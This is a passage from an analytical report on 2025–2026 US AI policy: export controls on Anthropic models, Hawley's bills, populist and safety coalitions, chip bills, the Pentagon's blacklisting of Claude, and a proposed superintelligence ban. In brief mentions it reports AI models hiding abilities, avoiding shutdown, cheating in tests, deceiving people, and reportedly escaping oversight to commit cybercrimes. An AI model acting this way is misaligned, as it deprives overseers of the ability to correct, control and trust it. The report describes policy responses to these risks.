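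Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule would not normally justify restricting Canadians.

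It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software generally did not. Commerce could answer that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. Under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, also weakens the department's case, since Congress would hardly need to grant it power over remote access if it already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

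The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 American companies and agencies on a government-approved list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised in return to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, though it was under no order to do so. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

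For a few weeks, the government decided who could use some of the most advanced American models. MacCarthy called this a "de-facto licensing regime". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

### Reactions to the June order

Some of the strongest doubts came from people who had worked on restricting China's access to technology. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Saif Khan, who had argued for chip controls in his research at CSET. He expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, which Washington can't switch off. Daniel Remler of CNAS said the industry was "kind of frozen in place" while Chinese companies were moving as fast as they could. Officials also had a hawkish reason for the restrictions. Semafor reported that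 they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for the whole industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool" for the purpose.

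The order is hard for safety advocates to judge. The government finally stopped a company from offering a model that officials considered dangerous, which the AI Safety Institute never had the power to do. But it acted on warnings from other companies, in a confidential letter, and published no test that the models had failed or would have to pass. This falls far short of the binding standards that safety groups want, and MacCarthy's alternative comes closer. He would have a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and have authorised auditors test every model against them before release. Chinese open-weight models would also have to pass before American websites could host them.

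### What the security mandate preserved

The centre still measures whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, and it still has agreements with developers. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes joint work with the British institute in summer 2026. The network that first met in San Francisco still exists, but its name now refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. The centre has also published research on models that cheat in tests, and guidance on handling incidents while a model is still in training. Both relate to loss of control, so the word "demonstrable" has not kept the centre from working on that subject.

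The centre no longer lists public safety and individual rights among its concerns, and its international role is nearly the opposite of what it was. Much of its public work now consists of testing Chinese models. With a budget of $10 million, it must be taking staff away from other work to do this, although nobody outside the centre knows which tests those staff would otherwise have run.

It is harder to know whether security framing saved the institute. The March 2025 letter proposed a security focus to the administration, which adopted one three months later, but Lutnick may have wanted that anyway. The plan that sources described to Axios in May kept the word "safety" and most of the institute's duties, which suggests that closure was not the only alternative. AI companies also had their own reasons to want a single point of contact in government, and might have saved the institute without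 help from safety advocates or hawks.

The British institute also took a security name and has about eight times as much money as the American centre, so the security label alone can't explain why the American centre is so poorly funded. The comparison is rough, though, because British ministers had not cancelled the policy that created their institute. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in Washington.

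## The populist right: separation from China and frontier AI safety bills

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would outlaw most AI trade and research between the United States and China. In September he introduced another that would make testing compulsory for the biggest models. CAISI tests American models only when their developers agree.

Hawley is a leading figure on the populist right, the part of Trump's coalition that claims to speak for workers, families and churches against big business. Its members worry about China, as hawks do, but many also say openly that they fear advanced AI. Safety advocates therefore don't need to reframe their concerns to interest populists, but they have to decide how to respond to the populists' other demands, which include limits on visas and on research with China.

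### The decoupling bill

Hawley introduced his first bill on 29 January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had sent American technology shares tumbling with a cheap and capable model. He wanted "cutting China off from American ingenuity", as he put it in Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*. The text, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), contains three bans:

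- From 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property from China, or export it there.
- Americans could not do AI research in China, or anywhere with a Chinese university, company or government body. They also could not send research information to China or receive it from there.
- After a year, Americans could not own part of a Chinese AI company, or lend it money, if it supported China's Military-Civil Fusion policy, helped develop surveillance or was implicated in human rights abuses.

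Anyone who deliberately broke the trade ban would face the existing penalties for export control violations, which a DigiAlps headline gave as 20 years in jail or a $1 million fine. Breaking the research ban would bring fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals. Offenders would also lose their federal contracts, grants and licences, and could get no federal funding for five years. The bill counts permanent residents as Americans and would add the research offence to the "aggravated felonies" for which the government can deport them.

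*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, by the Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2025), made the most detailed objections. It pointed out that the bill defines AI to include any software that uses computation to "determine outcomes" or "collect data", which is practically all software. American companies also depend on free code that Chinese engineers helped to write. Chinese organisations have contributed to PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, so using it could count as importing Chinese AI. An American who posted code online could be guilty of exporting it if a Chinese company downloaded it. Since the 1980s, a presidential directive has protected basic research from restrictions like these.

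Gupta and Reddie found that 19 percent of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author, which shows how much American research the ban could affect. Ten percent of Chinese papers had an American one. The same joint papers produce both percentages, so the gap means only that China publishes nearly twice as many papers. It doesn't support Gupta and Reddie's suggestion that Americans seek out Chinese partners more often than the reverse.

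The bill makes no exception for safety research. An American who worked with a Chinese university on keeping AI under human control could face the same fine as one who helped the university build a more powerful model. Downloading a Chinese model to test it for dangerous abilities could also break the import ban.

The American Institute of Physics' page on the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* lists no co-sponsors, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records no progress since the bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Gupta and Reddie expected the bill to fail without heavy changes, which is consistent with its record so far.

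### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced his second bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top eight-bit speed would need nearly five months to perform that many operations.

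The model underneath DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, assuming six operations per weight for each token. This is a thirtieth of the second bill's threshold, so that bill would not have covered DeepSeek, whose success prompted the first bill. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

Within 90 days of enactment, the Energy Department, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, would have to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and provide whatever the department requested, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model, even as a free download, and would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. Testers would try to jailbreak the models at least as skilfully as real attackers. They would also look for "scheming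 behavior", such as a model hiding its abilities or trying to avoid shutdown.

The bill doesn't set a pass mark. It bans release only if the developer doesn't take part in testing, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done terribly in every test. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the department would have no power to regulate developers, but calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money.

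The bill also creates a security problem, because the weights of several leading American models could end up in one department, making it a very attractive target for the state hackers RAND has studied. The bill calls for a "secure" programme but sets no standard for protecting what developers hand over.

The most unusual part of the bill deals with superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can work independently towards broad goals for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and perhaps modify itself in ways that escape human control. The Energy Department would help Congress judge whether existing systems might reach superintelligence, and propose ways of "preventing or managing" it, including nationalisation. Within 360 days the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and update it every year. The programme would end after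 seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The recommendations would have to include proposals for continuously monitoring AI hardware and how people use it. Unlike monitoring under the Chip Security Act, this could cover chips inside the United States and what they are computing, so it comes closer to what a treaty would need.

| | Decoupling bill | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Hawley | Hawley and Blumenthal |
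| Main concern | Chinese progress with American help | Loss of control, weapons, and harm to infrastructure, workers and civil liberties |
| Who would have to comply | Anyone trading, researching or investing in AI with China | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Penalties | Up to $100 million for organisations that break the research ban | At least $1 million a day |
| Agencies | Mainly Commerce and Justice | Energy |
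| Status | In the Senate Judiciary Committee | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

The first bill does not mention accidents or loss of control. Because the second refers to foreign adversaries without naming China, a safety advocate can support it without accepting anything in the first.

Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows no action on the second bill since its referral to the committee that Ted Cruz chairs. According to the magazine UnHerd, Cruz has said on his podcast that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

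The second bill has enthusiastic support from at least part of the safety movement. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a personal post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, welcomed it as "an exciting step", partly because it takes superintelligence seriously. The author wanted the bill to also require developers to disclose a model before they train it or use it internally, because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before its release. The author also wanted the department's recommendations to explain how the United States would make sure that nobody was building superintelligence abroad, most likely through verifiable agreements.

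The second request is hard to reconcile with Hawley's earlier decoupling bill. American and Chinese scientists would probably have to develop verification methods together, and the bill could make that a crime.

### Workers, families and churches

In April 2025, UnHerd divided the people shaping Trump's AI policy into accelerationists, security hawks and the populist right. The populists include religious traditionalists, who see the attempt to build a superhuman mind as close to heresy, and workers whose communities lost factories to foreign trade. American Compass, Oren Cass's think tank, speaks for the workers and wants AI to strengthen the middle class rather than replace it.

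UnHerd expected populists to oppose both a new cold war with China and trade policies that sacrifice American workers. Their hostility to China therefore differs from the hawks'. Someone who blames China for a closed factory may want to stay out of a war over Taiwan, and might accept a deal with Beijing that a hawk would reject.

Steve Bannon, who worked in Trump's first White House and now hosts the *War Room* podcast, has warned his audience for more than a year that AI could destroy jobs. He was also angry about the decision to let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, according to The Fulcrum. Senator Jim Banks promoted the GAIN AI Act on Bannon's podcast as a way to keep chips for Americans. That goal is in tension with Bannon's warnings about jobs, because the likely American buyers were the companies whose products he expects to put his listeners out of work.

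Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, whom he called "a representative of Big Tech". He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for families and child safety.

Security think tanks rarely make these demands. They mostly want to keep chips and weights away from rivals, and they treat American AI companies as assets to protect, while many populists see those companies as a threat. Hawley included some of these concerns in his second bill, which lists serious damage to "healthy labor markets" as an AI incident alongside loss of control.

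In a May 2026 letter, more than 60 Trump allies asked him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. Bannon and about three dozen church leaders signed it, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The letter compares advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warns that models could help people design biological weapons. It also describes threats to children, workers and Americans' "way of life". The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes the letter's complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public.

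The letter went further than Hawley's bill by asking for government approval as well as testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from approval. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models less than a month later, but there is no sign that the letter influenced the decision.

### Humans First

Humans First, the group that organised the letter, began inside the safety movement. Joe Allen, who covered technology for Bannon's programme, discussed the idea in summer 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Allen did not expect AI to ruin humanity but thought warnings about it could be the basis of a popular movement. Zhang and a colleague set up the organisation in January 2026, and the center lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

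The group started as nonpartisan, with separate coalitions for the left and the right. Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party activist, ran the conservative side. She had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, had recommended her as someone who could bring in ordinary conservatives.

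At a New York meeting in March, organisers promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies. Spitfire News reported that the list included Anthropic, which many safety advocates consider more careful than its rivals. A month later, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer in charge. She said the two sides spoke to their supporters too differently to share a group. Allen, who wanted to stay nonpartisan, left the organisation.

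Accelerationists call Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign that hides its backers. The group borrowed money from the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024. In summer 2026 Kremer said that Humans First had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how big it was. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that she denied taking any money from Dustin Moskovitz and said she didn't know who he was. Transformer, whose main funder is also Open Philanthropy, reported that she had only recently heard of effective altruism.

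Nvidia's complaints about "doomers" behind Republican proposals would be easier to defend for Humans First than for the GAIN AI Act, since a safety group supplied Humans First's founders and initial funding. But its supporters are real. At a protest in New Jersey that summer, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people marching against a data centre in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. They included Democrats and Republicans, and few knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

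The group has also moved away from its founders' main concern. In August it launched a bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt", which Parks (2026) described in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* as a campaign against making local people pay for Big Tech's infrastructure. Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* lists seven risks of AI, including job loss and danger to "our values", and puts existential risk last. The group says it does not want a national ban on building data centres.

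In October 2026, Humans First published its "America First AI Policy" platform, which combined guardrails on AI with export controls and visa restrictions, as Gold reported. Hawley had addressed these two concerns in separate bills. The America First Policy Institute, a different organisation, has a similarly named *America First AI Agenda*, but it starts from the goal of American leadership in developing and adopting AI.

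### Visas and Chinese researchers

The main argument for keeping out Chinese researchers is the risk of espionage. UnHerd reported that Senator Tom Cotton had proposed barring citizens of China and other adversaries from working in the national laboratories. If Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme used those laboratories, such a rule would reduce the risk of a spy gaining access to model weights, but it would also shrink the pool of qualified testers.

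American AI companies depend heavily on foreigners. Lawfare reported an estimate that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their first degrees outside the United States. Skilled workers usually come on the H-1B visa, and about 65 percent of those who get it work in computing, according to Brookings. During Trump's first term, the H-1B refusal rate peaked at 15 percent in 2018. Chinese and Indian citizens already have some of the most limited options for staying in the country legally.

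Hawley's decoupling bill would stop Americans from working with Chinese citizens who work for or on behalf of a Chinese organisation, so it would not automatically cover a Chinese student at Berkeley. But many Chinese doctoral students are still finishing papers with colleagues at their old universities. Gupta and Reddie asked whether an American university that hosted such a student could be guilty of aiding and abetting. They expected that Chinese students who had to cut those ties might go elsewhere.

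Visa restrictions have drawbacks even for a safety advocate who might welcome them as a way to slow American companies. Researchers whom the United States turned away would keep working on AI, and some would join Chinese companies. The restrictions would also hurt safety research, which recruits from the same universities as the American companies.

### Republican votes and their price

This coalition is attractive mainly because safety rules need Republican votes. In a 2025 Pew poll that Transformer cites, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said they were more worried than excited about AI in daily life. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats wanted guardrails. All but one Republican senator joined the Democrats in 2025 to oppose a federal ban on state AI rules.

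Safety groups have put money into winning over the populist right. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). After the midterm elections, Gage (2026, *The AI factions*) counted "MAGA Populists" as one of six camps in AI politics, but not as one of the three that had spent serious money on the elections. These populists can offer safety groups voters and access to Trump.

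Several safety groups have already joined them publicly. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026. The Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, labour unions and Progressive Democrats of America also signed it. Its 33 principles include a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms, according to the Future of Life Institute. These demands target AI companies rather than China, so safety groups can work with religious conservatives without supporting visa restrictions.

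Jason Hausenloy, the policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, said in a personal capacity that the center's mission aligned with that of Humans First. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a broad coalition requires "ideological discomfort". Others in the movement prefer to organise across party lines. One grassroots group founded in January 2026 is working towards a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control.

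It is harder to find safety organisations that openly object to the coalition. Zilan Qian has warned that calling export controls "AI safety" damages the cause of AI safety in China, and this would apply even more strongly to a ban on joint research. Spitfire News objected from the left, pointing out that the Trump administration would enforce any federal law the coalition won. It also warned that rules to protect children from chatbots could require adults to upload identity documents.

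So far the benefits and drawbacks for safety advocates are mostly hypothetical, since neither of Hawley's bills has advanced and the visa restrictions are only a proposal. The Risk Evaluation Act looks like a good deal for safety advocates, because they can support it without backing any policy on China. The Humans First platform is a worse deal, because anyone who endorses all of it would be supporting visa restrictions in return for guardrails that the group has no power to put in place.

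Politicians may also use hostility to China against critics of AI. In September 2026 Trump began posting that opposition to AI was a conspiracy that led back to China. Two days later the Justice Department warned that people who further a foreign power's goals, even at public demonstrations, must notify the government or face prosecution. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, concluded that the warning was aimed at opponents of data centres, although it did not name any protests. Kremer had announced her bus tour a month earlier, so the accusation could apply to some of Trump's most loyal supporters.

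## Where the two camps want different things

In July 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the news that senators would add three chip bills to their defence bill. Rocco wrote for the group in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that this was a major step in protecting "America's competitive edge in AI". In September the group signed a letter telling senators that America's AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Hawks had been pushing the chip bills for months, but no hawkish think tank signed the letter.

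The two camps agree much more about the chip bills, which restrict what Americans may sell to China, than about which AI systems Americans may build and what the US government may do with them.

### Binding rules for American developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 19 other organisations and five individuals sent the letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. The signatories included Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as consumer groups such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. By their account, AI models had escaped human oversight and committed "cybersecurity crimes" that summer. Several whistleblowers had also come forward. The signatories concluded that the most advanced systems pose "plausibly existential risks to humanity".

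They made three demands of any federal law on AI:

- The government, not the companies, should set safety standards, and the standards should be binding.
- Independent auditors should examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, with or without the companies' consent (which CAISI needs).
- Federal rules should be a minimum that states can add to.

The conservative organisations American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action sent House leaders a very different letter supporting the chip bills, according to Semafor. They called American dominance in advanced chips "a national and economic security imperative" and said it was shortsighted to let adversaries buy the chips and tools they needed to challenge that dominance. American Compass added that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting gaps in the current controls.

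No organisation signed both letters. In July 2025 Oren Cass of American Compass and analysts from the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies joined Brad Carson in protesting against the H20 sales, but none of their organisations joined his group in asking for binding standards. The Institute for Family Studies did, but it belongs to the populist right. The organisers of the standards letter may not have invited the hawks. They had also largely stopped using security arguments, since their letter mentions national security once and never mentions China.

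Support between the camps has therefore gone mostly one way. Safety groups have endorsed the hawks' chip bills, while the hawks' think tanks have given little visible support to the safety groups' main demand at home.

### Why the chip bills moved and the safety bills did not

The day before the September letter, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had several AI safety bills but not enough votes to pass any. Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but had not released it. Ted Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill, wasn't sure the parties could agree.

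The White House also opposed the chip bills, Semafor reported, so Trump's opposition doesn't fully explain the difference. State laws were a bigger obstacle for the safety bills. Only the federal government controls exports, so the chip bills did not require Congress to decide whether to override the states. A bill from Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would make large developers publish safety frameworks, but also override state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates opposed it for that reason, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, would not accept weak federal rules in place of state ones. Safety advocates therefore helped hold up one of the few bills with sponsors in both parties. They may have been right to do so, since California, New York and Illinois had already passed laws on frontier AI.

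The chip bills were also simpler to design, because the Commerce Department already licenses chip exports and Congress had only to change the conditions. To set binding safety standards, Congress would have to decide who writes them, how to test a model and what happens if the model fails. The sponsors of the safety bills don't even agree on which department should be in charge. Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose Energy. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down.

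Trahan chose Commerce because she wanted the work "out in the open where the public can see it", not "buried inside the national security apparatus". If safety advocates persuade Congress that AI is a national security problem, they may get a regulator whose findings are secret.

Both causes benefited from scandal in autumn 2026. The whistleblowers and the escaped models had alarmed Congress by September, and in November Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a "bipartisan eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment". By then the three chip bills were ready. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three by July, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report that called their likely place in the defence bill "a big win for China hawks". Safety advocates had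 no bill with that much support when Congress became alarmed about the whistleblowers and the escaped models.

The defence bill could in principle have helped safety advocates. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to add an exemption from competition law for AI. The exemption could let rival developers agree to slow down without being sued for collusion. But it would not require them to slow down, and the September letter was a demand for mandatory rules.

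Finally, the argument that the US must stay ahead of China helps the chip bills but hurts many of the safety bills. Johnson said there could be no moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China". Standards and audits would slow companies far less than a moratorium, but an opponent can make the same objection to any rule that slows American developers.

### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

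In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred them from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's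 products within 180 days. Trump also banned the company across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations. China hawks have a reason to agree with him, since a military preparing for war with China will not want a supplier deciding how it may fight.

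But people with security careers took both sides. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* reports that more than two dozen former officials, academics and technology policy specialists wrote to Congress in Anthropic's defence. They included Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and Donald Arthur, a retired vice admiral. Carson, a former Pentagon official, told Gizmodo that the blacklisting set a dangerous precedent.

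The signatories argued in the hawks' terms. They wrote that supply chain designations existed to protect the country from "companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow", and that blacklisting an American company would weaken American competitiveness. They also asked Congress to set clear policies on AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This request resolves an apparent contradiction in Carson's position. In September his group wanted the government, not the companies, to set the rules, but in the Pentagon dispute he defended a company that had set its own. If Congress had legislated on these two uses, the limits would not have depended on a contract that the Pentagon could refuse to sign.

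Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Anthropic was considering an appeal to the full court.

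Amodei's open support for export controls did not protect Anthropic when it refused something the Pentagon wanted.

### Do race talk and existential risk lower standards?

Some critics think AI safety advocates helped create the pressure for military AI. Khlaaf and West (2025) made this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Their argument is about risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone has to act.

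Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found the study of technological risk, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and that designers should aim for one in 100 million. If everyone in a country of 300 million faced these risks, the upper limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the target would allow three. Starr maintained during an arms race with the Soviet Union that engineers should measure such risks, and that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide which ones to accept.

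Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of taking over both jobs. They argue that talk of a race with China makes any delay look dangerous, while talk of human extinction makes ordinary failures look small. As a result, they say, the military can adopt a system that would not have met the older standards. They also object that developers have replaced tests of whether a system is fit for a particular job with general tests of its "capabilities" or "alignment". For example, a model that refuses every request for help with a biological weapon could still mistake an ambulance for a tank. The AI Now Institute calls such general tests a weak substitute for the military's existing methods.

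This last criticism is convincing. Tests for catastrophic misuse were not designed to show whether a model can identify a target, so passing them should not count as evidence that it can.

The broader accusation treats two beliefs as one, though many people don't hold them equally. Fearing that AI could kill everyone doesn't by itself give someone a reason to want unreliable AI in weapons. It gives them a reason to hurry only if they also think it would be worse for China to get ahead. Khlaaf and West therefore have a good case against people who hold both beliefs, including some AI executives, but a much weaker one against safety advocates who want everyone to slow down.

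Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for this reply. The company has warned about catastrophic AI and supported keeping chips from China, so it is the kind of developer the two authors had in mind. Yet it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough, which is close to the two authors' own objection. It says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business. The September letter's demand that government set the standards is also close to what the two authors wanted.

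The appeals court's reasoning fits their warning better. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. An unexpected shutdown would endanger soldiers who depended on the model. But an unreliable model that keeps running is also dangerous, and the majority still found it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic's restrictions as the security risk.

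### Banning superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. They unveiled the bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

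Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. Individuals who tried to develop or deploy such a system would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

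The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting and get approval before releasing anything. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill separately bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as being able to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Under the first definition, a prosecutor could argue that leading models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and a court would have to decide how broad the range must be.

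Safety advocates are divided on the bill. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had called three weeks earlier for a verifiable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban, saying he wanted "a more measured approach".

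Hawks had given their reason for rejecting a ban before this one was proposed. In June Senator Jim Banks and Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China was eroding America's lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*). If even a small loss of that lead is a serious danger, then so is a pause. At a hearing that month, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". "Superintelligence" is his preferred word for AI, so he may have meant the technology in general.

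A hawk and a safety advocate could disagree about a ban even if they wanted the same things. Suppose both give a score of 100 to a superintelligence under American control, 50 to a world with no superintelligence, and 0 to a superintelligence controlled by China or by nobody. The hawk expects America to build it first and thinks there is a 90 percent chance of keeping it under control. Building it then has an expected score of 90, while even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban scores only 50. The hawk should prefer the ban only if the chance of control is below 50 percent.

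The safety advocate thinks the chance of control is 10 percent, so building it is worth 10 and a worldwide ban is far better. A ban on Americans alone would be worth 50 if no other country went ahead and nothing if one did, so the advocate should prefer even this ban to building if there is more than a 20 percent chance that every other country will hold back. For the hawk, a ban on Americans alone is always worse than building.

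These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each camp would have to change its mind about. Evidence that American developers cannot control what they are building might persuade this hawk to accept a ban, but more evidence about China's intentions wouldn't.

Sanders and Casar want a ban on superintelligence that would bind Americans immediately, and they would use international agreements and export controls to stop it from being built elsewhere. A supporter of the ban can therefore consistently back the chip bills, because an American pause is less risky if China has fewer chips. Hawks want the same controls so that America can win the AI race.

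Casar acknowledged that some critics, including people in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not answer the objection about China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, came closer that day by calling for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

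### Who got their way

| Dispute | What safety advocates wanted | What hawks wanted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and tracking | Tighter controls | Tighter controls | Three bills in the planned defence package |
| Rules for American developers | Binding standards and independent audits | No common position | No federal standards |
| Military use of AI | Limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Security figures on both sides | Pentagon can exclude Claude; a judge blocked the wider bans |
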